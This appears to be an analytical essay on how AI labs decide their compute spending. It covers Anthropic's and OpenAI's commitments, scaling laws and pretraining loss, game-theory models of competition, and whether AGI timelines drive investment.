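Other counts of the commitments are lower, including $441 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), written after the first filing in October, and $637 billion in The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* These articles may have counted different contracts, so we can't use the increase to $900.9 billion to work out how much computing power Anthropic bought in two weeks.

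The commitments are still risky because, as Kahn points out, Anthropic has to pay for the compute even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. Amodei told Chang that the company raises money as a buffer against uncertain demand. The $131 billion it had in October would cover the first year's $70.7 billion almost twice. This reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, so Anthropic can order more compute than a poorer company with the same forecast could.

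### OpenAI's larger bet

OpenAI made large commitments earlier, when it had much less revenue. In a post on X in November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The company expected to end that year with a little over $20 billion in annualized revenue, so its commitments were about 70 times that. Anthropic's $900.9 billion is about 13 times its estimated annualized revenue in June 2026.

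Altman justified the spending without citing a date for AGI. He argued that OpenAI had to start immediately because large data centers take a long time to build, and that its research looked promising enough to justify a much larger scale. He also thought that having too little compute was more likely than having too much, and a more serious danger. In terms of the stocking rule, he thought that demand would probably be high and that *u* was larger than *o*. He accepted that OpenAI should fail if it made a mistake it couldn't fix, and said that other companies would continue to serve customers.

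Amodei told Patel that some companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded cool. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) notes that he didn't name them. If he meant OpenAI, the charge is hard to assess without seeing its plans, but its commitments don't obviously depend on AGI. They total $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year. If it kept tripling, it would rise from $20 billion to $180 billion by the end of 2027. That forecast is optimistic for any company, but it only requires the existing trend to continue for two years.

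OpenAI's "commitments" may also have been more flexible than the word implies. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. That is less than half of the original total, although that total also covered several years after 2030.

Amodei contrasted his caution with other companies' behavior, but by November 2026 Anthropic had made commitments of a similar size to those Altman had announced a year earlier. The main difference was that Anthropic had waited until it had the revenue. Waiting left it short of computing power in the spring, while OpenAI took a greater risk of paying for data centers it couldn't fill.

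### Dividing the compute

Once its data centers open, a company has to divide their computing power between serving customers (inference) and research, which includes experiments and full training runs. Amodei told Patel that companies choose the total in advance but demand determines the split. The table extends his stylized example of a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute and earns three dollars for each dollar spent on inference.

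| Revenue from customers | Compute for inference | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $225 billion | $75 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

Patel asked why Anthropic told investors it would be profitable from 2028, just when it might want to spend everything on a larger country of geniuses. According to Amodei, a profit mostly means that a company underestimated demand. If demand is higher than expected, profits rise and less compute is left for research. If demand is lower, the company loses money but has more compute for research, so it may train a better model. The 2028 profit forecast is therefore weak evidence about when he expects AGI.

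Patel also asked why a company should spend only half on research. If research produces AGI, the company could spend 70% on it and give up the profit. Amodei replied that each extra dollar of training achieves less than the one before, so the last $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He argued that neither extreme would work, because a company that served no customers couldn't raise the money for next year's compute, and one that trained no new models would soon lose its customers to a competitor with better models.

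Anthropic devoted about 80% of its spending on computing and infrastructure to research in the first half of 2026, a much larger share than in Amodei's example. This was during the shortage, when Amodei's account suggests that customer demand should have left less computing power for research. The company may have protected its research deliberately, or it may have been unable to move some of that spending to customers quickly. Either way, leaders seem to have more control over the split than Amodei's example implies. A leader who expected AGI very soon could favor research without buying more chips.

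Judging by the same figures, a shortage seems to have been more costly than in the illustration. Anthropic earned nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. If the next dollar of compute had earned as much, *u* would have been almost 6, and under the stocking rule Anthropic would have bought enough compute to meet the 85th percentile of demand for inference. But the next dollar would probably have earned less than the average one, and this calculation leaves out research and staff.

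### Choosing the size of a training run

To plan a training run, researchers first train small models with different amounts of compute and measure the loss, or prediction error, of each. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls as a power law as the model, the data and the compute grow, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Researchers extend this line to the size of the planned run to predict its loss. They can use the same measurements to decide how to divide the compute between a larger model and more data.

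In its simplest form, the law is

loss = *k* × compute^(−α)

where *k* and α come from the small runs. OpenAI's researchers found an α of about 0.05 in 2020. With that value, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. To get another 11%, the company has to multiply its compute by ten again. If the first improvement came from replacing a $1 billion run with a $10 billion one, the next needs a $100 billion run.

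This is why Amodei thought the last $20 billion would achieve so little. Increasing a training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by 1.4, which reduces the loss by only 1.7%. He said reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, follows a similar pattern. In this stage, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and is adjusted according to how well it did. Its scores rise with the logarithm of the training time. Patel noted that nobody has published a scaling law for this stage comparable to the one for pretraining, the first stage.

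Patel also objected that "diminishing returns on a genius could be quite high". A 1.7% reduction in loss might be worth a fortune if it turned a good model into one that could do original science. The scaling law predicts only the loss, so it can't show whether that would happen.

The company also has to predict how much the new model will earn. In an example Amodei gave Patel, a company spends $1 billion on training a model, then earns $4 billion from it the next year and pays $1 billion to serve customers. The model makes a profit of $2 billion. But in that second year the company also spends $10 billion on training the next model, so it loses $7 billion. If the new model earns four times its training cost, as the old one did, it will bring in $40 billion. The company is therefore betting that revenue will grow tenfold, and it can make that bet without predicting when AGI will arrive.

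A lab needs computing power for some large experiments as well as for the final training run, because small runs aren't always a reliable guide to large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that become more useful as runs get larger. In an example with invented numbers, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A company that tested this method only in small runs might discard it.

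Companies can also improve a model by using better data or a better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a company could match the old results with about 1/44 of the compute. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the figures may be quite different for leading companies' much larger runs. But a company that can buy or create better data may need a smaller run than the scaling law suggests.

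### What OpenAI's record of pretraining loss can tell a buyer

Companies rarely publish the losses they use for planning, but OpenAI released some of its own on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should use loss to compare models and agree on safety standards, and decided that this mattered more than hiding OpenAI's position from competitors.

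*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. After the words "I really like", for example, the model assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities across every word or piece of a word in the test data. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right answer a probability of e^(−0.99) ≈ 37%.

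The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative" abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed for METR the losses of 13 models on code from OpenAI that the models had not seen in training. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, a company whose model has a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.69 in five to six months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

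Compute alone probably can't explain the faster rate. With an α of 0.05, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about seven times as much compute:

(0.76 ÷ 0.69)^(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 6.9

If training compute triples each year, this takes about 21 months. To do it in under six months, OpenAI would need better methods or data, or an unusually large increase in the size of its training runs. This estimate is rough because the α for OpenAI's code could be quite different from the 2020 value.

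A company buying chips would want to know whether larger training runs or better methods caused the improvement. If larger runs caused it, the company has to keep buying chips to continue it. Better methods would let the company train a better model on the chips it already has, though they would also make each new chip more useful. OpenAI's chart doesn't show which was responsible because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead.

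gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the acceleration came after OpenAI solved a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. It could then apply two years of accumulated research and use compute it already had. Brockman similarly described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, much of the fast progress in 2026 was catching up, and a company that planned its purchases by extending the new trend would expect too much progress too soon.

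Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits gw's account. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might result from measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it had little unseen data to test with.

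Even an accurate loss forecast leaves out much of what customers pay for. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had similar pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but isn't affected by reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

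Measures of capability didn't speed up in 2026 as sharply as improvements in OpenAI's model loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR published on December 5. Models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, and METR suggests that this could explain the mismatch, though it says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, a company planning its compute has to consider more than the training run. It also has to forecast how much customers will ask the model to write, because longer outputs use more inference compute.

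## Would competition drive larger training runs even if AGI were far away?

Competition alone can probably make AI companies spend more on developing models, as long as a better model wins enough customers to pay for itself. But AGI forecasts can also matter. In simple economic models, companies spend more when AGI is closer, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has cited the chance of early superintelligence as a reason for building so many data centers. Competition also explains the growth of research budgets better than the growth of individual training runs, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with surprisingly little compute.

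### From customers to larger runs

The argument is that customers move to the best model, and building a better model requires a larger training run. A lab that stopped scaling up would therefore lose customers and the revenue that would have paid for its next run. A chief executive who expected AGI in 2100 would face the same pressure as one who expected it in 2028.

Some people conclude from this that competition is enough to make training runs grow, even with no AGI in prospect. Others draw the stronger conclusion that timelines make no difference to how much companies spend. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because companies could train larger models to keep up with rivals and still spend much less than they would if they expected AGI soon.

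In February 2026, Patel told Amodei that a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei largely agreed with him about customers and said that companies "will compete to push their research budgets up." But he also thinks that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things, even different kinds of coding, and that AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do. If he is right, a lab with a slightly weaker model would keep many of its customers.

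The argument that competition drives larger training runs is weakest where it assumes that a better model needs a larger run. On December 4, 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and some much less. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), adds that some of these models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

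A run of that size is cheap compared with Anthropic's budget. Suppose an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training and rents for $3 an hour. The run then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and costs about $210 million. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about 46 times as much. Both assumptions are rough, but even if the true cost were three times higher, most of the money probably went on other things, such as experiments, unreleased models and a few much larger runs.

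More accurately, a better model needs more research, which needs more compute. A lab's research budget could therefore grow quickly while its final training runs grow slowly. Better algorithms don't remove the pressure to buy chips, because if two labs use the same methods, the one with more compute should still get the better model. Patel remarked that few technologies spread as fast as progress in AI algorithms. A rival can copy a method but has to buy its own data center, so compute may be one of a lab's more lasting advantages.

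### Two labs and no AGI

A simple game shows when competition alone is enough to drive larger training runs. In the game, AGI is impossible, and two labs share a market worth 100 a year after the cost of serving customers. A larger training run costs 25. If both labs scale up, or neither does, they split the market equally. If only one does, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The table shows what one lab earns.

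| | Rival scales up | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lab scales up | 50 − 25 = 25 | 80 − 25 = 55 |
| Lab doesn't | 20 | 50 |

Each company earns more by scaling up, whatever its rival does. It earns 25 instead of 20 if the rival scales up, and 55 instead of 50 if the rival doesn't. Both therefore scale up and earn 25 each, although they would have earned 50 each if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to real AI companies.

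We can work out when this happens. Let *s* be the revenue of a lab that scales up alone, and *c* the cost of the run. Against a rival that doesn't scale up, the run pays if *s* − *c* > 50. Against one that does, it pays if 50 − *c* > 100 − *s*. Both conditions come to the same thing:

*c* < *s* − 50

Competition drives a larger training run only if the run costs less than the revenue it takes from the rival. In the example, the run costs 25 and takes 30. If the leader's revenue were only 60, the run would take 10 and still cost 25. After costs, a lab that scaled up alone would earn 35 instead of 50, and a lab that matched its rival's run would earn 25 instead of 40, so neither would scale up.

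So the weak claim depends on how many customers would switch to the lab with the best model. Patel's two months suggest that nearly all of them would, while Amodei's view that models have different strengths suggests that fewer would.

The game also explains only one large run. If the next run costs three times as much, or 75, and still wins 30% of the market, it is profitable only if the market is worth more than 75 ÷ 0.3 = 250. Competition can therefore keep making runs larger only while revenue grows, or while investors believe it will. AI revenue has recently grown fast enough to make this plausible.

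Amodei told Patel that the growth in the industry's compute can't go on forever. Compute has been growing about threefold a year, but he expects AI to raise economic growth to only 10–20% a year. He thinks companies will eventually spend roughly the same on each new model as on the last. That limit may not be far away. Amodei roughly estimates that the industry will spend $3–4.5 trillion in 2029. If that tripled three more times, it would reach $80–120 trillion, about the size of today's world economy.

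In the example, both labs lose from the race only because the market has a fixed size. If two larger runs produced models good enough to enlarge the market from 100 to 160, each lab would earn 80 − 25 = 55, more than the 50 it would earn if neither scaled up. Competition would then push the labs toward larger runs that they wanted anyway. Revenue has grown so fast since 2023 that this case may describe recent years better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

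### Imitation and short-lived models

A lab could also let its rival pay for a large run and then copy the result. Fortune (2025) points out that when a company releases a powerful model openly, rivals can copy and adapt it. In a 2026 policy post, OpenAI predicted that models developed around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach "today's frontier".

Suppose the rival in the game can copy the leader's model for nothing after a delay. The leader takes 80 until then, and the two split the market equally for the rest of the year. Scaling up now wins 30 multiplied by the fraction of the year that the lead lasts. To be worth 25, the lead has to last

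25 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.83 of a year, or ten months.

If the rival needs only six months to catch up, the leader gains 15 from the run, too little to justify paying for it. Quick imitation can therefore stop the race even if the companies make no agreement and their AGI timelines don't change.

This hasn't happened so far, perhaps because the runs cost less than in the example. If a run costs 10 instead of 25, a four-month lead is enough to pay for it. Copying today's best model also doesn't give imitators the one that a leading lab releases in six months. But a lab that replaces its model twice a year has to pay for two runs, and at 25 each they would cost more than the 30 they bring in.

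A lab's lead has to last long enough for its model to earn back the cost of training. In Amodei's example, a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $3 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, or $250 million a month, so it takes four months to break even. If every model lost its margins after Patel's two months, each would recover only half its training cost, and labs could continue only as long as investors covered the loss. Probably either two months is too short as a general rule or Amodei's example is too generous.

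A company with another source of income can make it less profitable for its competitors to have the best model. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. According to Fortune, Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Meta's open model Llama didn't undercut the company's revenue or its ability to invest in research "like it does for closed providers." By giving away a good model, Meta could reduce what OpenAI or Anthropic earned from a slightly better one, and so reduce what they could profitably spend on the next.

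### Does a nearer AGI raise spending?

The two-lab game can't test the strong claim, because it has no AGI in it and the labs can't choose how much to spend. Economists use a contest model for problems like this. Each company picks an amount to spend, and its chance of winning a prize *V* equals its share of everyone's spending. If it spends *x* and its rivals spend *Y* in total, its expected profit is

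*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

The company should keep spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar. That happens when *V* × *Y* ÷ (*x* + *Y*)² = 1. With *n* equal companies, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* ÷ *n*²

Amodei expects AI to have three or perhaps four major companies, as cloud computing does, because entering the market costs so much. Three companies competing for a prize of 100 would each spend about 22, or 67 in total, and each would have an expected profit of 11. With four companies, each would spend about 19, but the total would rise to 75. Amodei similarly told Patel that when a few companies compete, their margins shrink but don't fall to zero.

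Companies spend in proportion to the value of the prize. Suppose the ordinary AI market is worth 100, AGI will be worth another 1,000 when it arrives, and companies discount future money by 10% a year. The table shows what each of three companies would spend, using invented numbers to illustrate the pattern.

| When AGI arrives | Value of winning today | Spending by each company |
|---|---|---|
| In 3 years | 851 | 189 |
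| In 20 years | 249 | 55 |
| In 50 years | 109 | 24 |
| Never | 100 | 22 |

The weak claim holds, because the companies spend 22 each even if AGI never arrives. But they spend more than eight times as much if it is three years away, so the strong claim is false. Differences between forecasts matter little when they all put AGI very far away. A company that moved its forecast from 50 years to never would cut its spending by less than a tenth.

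The result depends on what a company gains by leading now. If the leader of 2026 has no advantage in 2046, a company that expects AGI in 20 years has no reason to spend extra on it today. Expecting AGI sooner could even reduce spending if companies also expected a government to take over whichever of them built it, because winning would then be worth less to the company's owners. The strong claim holds exactly only if AGI adds nothing to the value of winning at any date, which few people who run AI companies seem to believe.

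Sarma and colleagues come close to the strong claim when they recommend that investment in innovation should continue "regardless of timeline beliefs". But they are advising mainly US policymakers, not describing what companies do. Their advice also concerns whether to keep investing, not how much, so a company could follow it and still invest five times as much after moving its forecast from 2045 to 2029.

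### Patent races and the value of waiting

The contest model resembles an older theory about companies racing for a patent. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each company makes one investment at the start. A larger investment raises its chance of making the discovery at any given moment, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. When more companies join, each invests less, but the discovery tends to come sooner because more are trying. Loury also found that companies invest more than would be best for society, because a company that finishes just ahead of a rival wins the whole prize even though everyone else gets the discovery only slightly sooner.

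Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) changed Loury's model so that companies keep paying until one of them wins, instead of paying for everything at the start. They found that each company then spends more when it has more rivals. AI companies do some of both, because they sign long contracts for data centers and pay for research year by year. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether another well-funded lab would make OpenAI spend more or less. In both versions, however, a more valuable prize makes every company spend more.

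Other theory gives companies a reason to hold back. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain that if a company can't undo an investment and will know more later, the chance to wait is valuable. It should invest now only if the expected profit outweighs the value of that chance.

Suppose a data center costs 100. In a year its owner will learn whether it is worth 180 or 60, and both are equally likely. Ignoring interest and the first year's income, the company's expected profit is:

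- building now: 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 20
- waiting, then building only if the news is good: 0.5 × (180 − 100) = 40

The company should wait. But if a rival is ready to build in the meantime and take some of the customers, a data center that opens late might be worth only 130 in the good case. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (130 − 100) = 15, and the company should build now. Steven Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) shows more generally that the value of waiting shrinks as the number of competitors grows, until companies invest almost as soon as they expect to cover their costs.

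This is a good explanation of why labs commit to data centers before they know when AGI will arrive or what customers will want. It doesn't support the strong claim, because the labs' expectations still matter. If the chance of the good outcome in the example falls from 50% to 25%, building now loses 10 on average, and the company shouldn't do it however many rivals it has. A forecast of early AGI can raise the company's estimate of that chance enough to justify building.

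Companies can also pay for part of an investment and decide on the rest later. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said the company was preparing data center sites so that it could add capacity quickly in later years, and forming partnerships that gave it "option value" for future compute. Land and buildings without chips presumably cost much less than a working data center, so Meta can keep up with its rivals without committing all its spending to one timeline.

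A company with plenty of cash has another reason to wait. Zuckerberg has pointed out that when railroads and internet cables were being built, many companies borrowed too much and failed when demand came late. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* quotes him calling the aftermath a "great opportunity to go buy more" of their assets. If AI companies also overbuild, those that held back could buy data centers cheaply, although by then the chips might be several generations old.

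### What Pichai and Zuckerberg argued

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet and Google, gave a version of the competition argument that doesn't depend on AGI. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, an analyst asked him whether the industry might have built too many data centers by the following year. He answered that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said that if Google built too much, it could use the infrastructure for years in its other businesses, such as search and YouTube, while failing to be at the front would do more harm.

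That supports the weak claim for spending on data centers, but not obviously for training runs. The analyst also asked whether larger models were about to stop improving. Pichai said a few projects would scale up their compute, but that other improvements were driving progress regardless of the result. Earlier in the call, he had said the leading models were "converging" on similar basic abilities. Such convergence might make it easier for customers to switch to a slightly better model. It also suggests that no company's spending had given it a lasting lead.

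Two years later, Google's cloud revenue was growing 82% a year. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed this to strong demand for AI infrastructure and products, so his bet seems to have paid off without AGI. But Google also sells compute to AI labs, including Anthropic, and the labs' orders may partly reflect their own AGI forecasts, so Google's growth doesn't show what demand would have been if nobody had expected AGI.

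Zuckerberg's best-known statement comes from a September 2025 podcast interview, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025). He said that it would be very unfortunate if Meta ended up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars", but that the risk of investing too little was higher. Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, compares this sum with the $600 billion Meta planned to spend in the United States through 2028.

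Zuckerberg's reason for spending the money was that superintelligence might arrive soon, although his remark can easily be read as saying that Meta would spend it whatever the timeline. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports his reasoning. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built as though it would take five, the company would be "out of position" for what he expected to be the most important technology in history.

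We can put this as a bet. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence arrives early, and *L* what Meta would lose by being unprepared. Building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence is late, so it is worth doing if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × $200 billion

*L* only has to exceed $200 billion if the chance of early superintelligence is 50%, but it has to exceed $1.8 trillion if the chance is 10%, and about $20 trillion if it is 1%. The last figure is far more than any company is worth. Someone nearly sure that superintelligence was decades away couldn't use this argument to justify the same spending.

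Zuckerberg made the connection more directly in another interview that year. Siegler, who writes about technology on the website Spyglass, quotes him saying that Meta should "bet and act as if" superintelligence would be ready in two to three years. If you believe that, he added, "you are going to invest hundreds of billions".

In the October earnings call he said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more, and that Meta was building early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". If superintelligence took longer, he said, Meta would use the extra compute to improve its apps and advertising. In the worst case, it would build more slowly until it needed all the capacity it already had.

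This fallback would reduce Meta's losses if the forecast is wrong, as Pichai's did for Google, so Meta can justify more spending than the $200 billion bet suggests. But Meta would still build more slowly if superintelligence were further away. Zuckerberg's argument relies on both competition and a belief that superintelligence may be close, which contradicts the claim that timelines make no difference.

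### When labs run out of money

A lab may want to match its rivals but lack the money. Zuckerberg said that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep raising money, which depends partly on economic conditions they can't control. Amodei limits Anthropic's spending because he fears bankruptcy.

If one lab in the two-lab game can't raise 25, it earns 20 while its rival earns 55. That lab will find the next run even harder to pay for and may drop out, which would weaken competition. In the contest model, total spending on a prize of 100 falls from 67 with three companies to 50 with two, and to zero with one, because there are no rivals to win customers from. The remaining company might still train better models to attract new customers, but not for fear of falling behind.

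A limit on money can also make the strong claim true for a while. Suppose each of the three companies in the table could raise at most 50. They would all spend 50 whether they expected AGI in three years or twenty, so switching between those forecasts would not change their spending. Chip supply may impose a similar limit when labs are already buying every chip they can get.

However, the limit can depend on when people expect AGI. Investors who expect it in three years will probably provide more money than those who expect it in twenty, and chip makers who share the shorter forecast will build more factories. Even if a lab's leaders would spend every dollar they could raise regardless of their own forecast, other people's forecasts would affect how much they could raise. Factories take years to build, so a change in forecasts would affect the supply of money sooner than the supply of chips.

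### Agreeing to slow down

If both labs in the two-lab game agreed not to scale up, each would earn 50 instead of 25. Either lab could then earn 5 more by secretly scaling up. If the game is repeated every year and the other lab retaliates by scaling up too, a lab that cheats gains 5 once and then loses 25 a year. So the labs should be able to keep the agreement if they can detect cheating and expect to compete for several more years.

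The agreement is much harder to sustain when AGI is near. Suppose that scaling up alone also raises a lab's chance of winning a prize worth 1,000 by ten percentage points. The lab then gains 105 by breaking the agreement, more than it would lose from four years of retaliation. If AGI ends the competition before those four years are up, there may be no retaliation at all. The pressure to cheat is therefore strongest when AGI seems close, which is also when people worry most about safety.

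AI leaders have described their own position in similar terms. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools needed to control the pace of AI. According to The Decoder, they said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not call for a pause. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

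OpenAI's leaders made more specific proposals in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wanted industry-wide limits based on perplexity, which rises and falls with pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the plan, each lab would adopt "common limits" on perplexity and other measures, and would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

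On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. But Altman and Brockman still supported competition, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it "drives progress", gives people a choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

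Kaplan answered for Anthropic on December 4. He offered to collaborate on shared measures and published the company's own figures. But he objected to relying on perplexity because he thought it misses much of what makes a model capable, labs could easily game it, and a limit on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

The last objection is that a limit on one kind of investment makes the others more attractive to labs that still want to win customers. Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.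 Ivanov isn't sure that they do, particularly since a cap would give labs a new reason to concentrate on other methods.

Limits on the size of training runs have a similar weakness. McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some very capable models, and 凤凰网 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower. backslashN worries that the disclosure undermines plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If a smaller cluster can train a dangerous model, inspectors have many more places to watch, and a lab that breaks an agreement is less likely to be caught.

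OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. If OpenAI kept that promise, a short enough timeline for such a rival would make it spend less on competing, whereas in the contest model a shorter timeline leads companies to spend more. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival was close enough.

So far, the labs have shared information that could help competitors, but they have not given up training runs. Sarma and colleagues expected competition to make companies reluctant to share measurements of how much AI was speeding up their research. Pachocki and McCandlish both acknowledged that publishing their companies' data would help competitors, but published it anyway. This is some evidence that competition doesn't decide everything these companies do, but a lab loses far less by publishing a graph than by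 letting a rival train the better model.

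## Does the spending record show that timelines matter?

The spending record shows that paying customers matter a great deal, but it is only weak evidence that timelines do. The leaders who expect AGI soonest don't run the companies that spend the most, and companies have rarely adjusted their spending when a leader changed a forecast. But revenue, competition and belief in early AGI have all grown since 2023, so belief could still explain part of the spending, especially on research.

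### What each explanation predicts

A company might buy compute because its leaders expect AGI soon, because they fear falling behind a rival, or because customers want more AI than it can supply. The table shows what we would expect to see if each reason were the main one.

| | Belief in near AGI | Fear of rivals | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spends the most | Leaders with the earliest dates | Companies in a close race or trying to catch up | Companies whose revenue grows fastest |
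| What the money buys | Research and large training runs | Whatever rivals are buying | Mostly inference |
| What reduces spending | A later date | A rival drops out, or all agree to slow down | Customers leave |
| What happens to spare chips | The company trains on them | The company keeps them from rivals | The company rents them out |

Low spending doesn't prove that a leader doubts their own forecast. Amodei expected powerful AI soon but still limited Anthropic's spending, because being off by a year could have bankrupted the company. Comparisons between companies and over time are therefore more useful than any single budget.

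### Training runs and data centers

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Better chips can account for the difference, since chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2.

The largest training run with a public estimate is the one that produced xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the run would cost between $0.7 billion and $1 billion. Other companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them. Greenblatt has guessed that Claude Mythos Preview took around 10²⁷ operations, and Todd notes that Anthropic charges about five times as much for it,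 which suggests a model about five times as large.

The next table compares training runs with the overall growth of computing capacity. The last row comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and the others come from Epoch AI, including *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| What grew | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in leading training runs, since 2020 | 5 times |
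| Cost of training | 3.5 times |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025 | About 4 times |
| World's stock of AI compute, 2025 | About 3 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to the third quarter of 2026 | 1.84 times |

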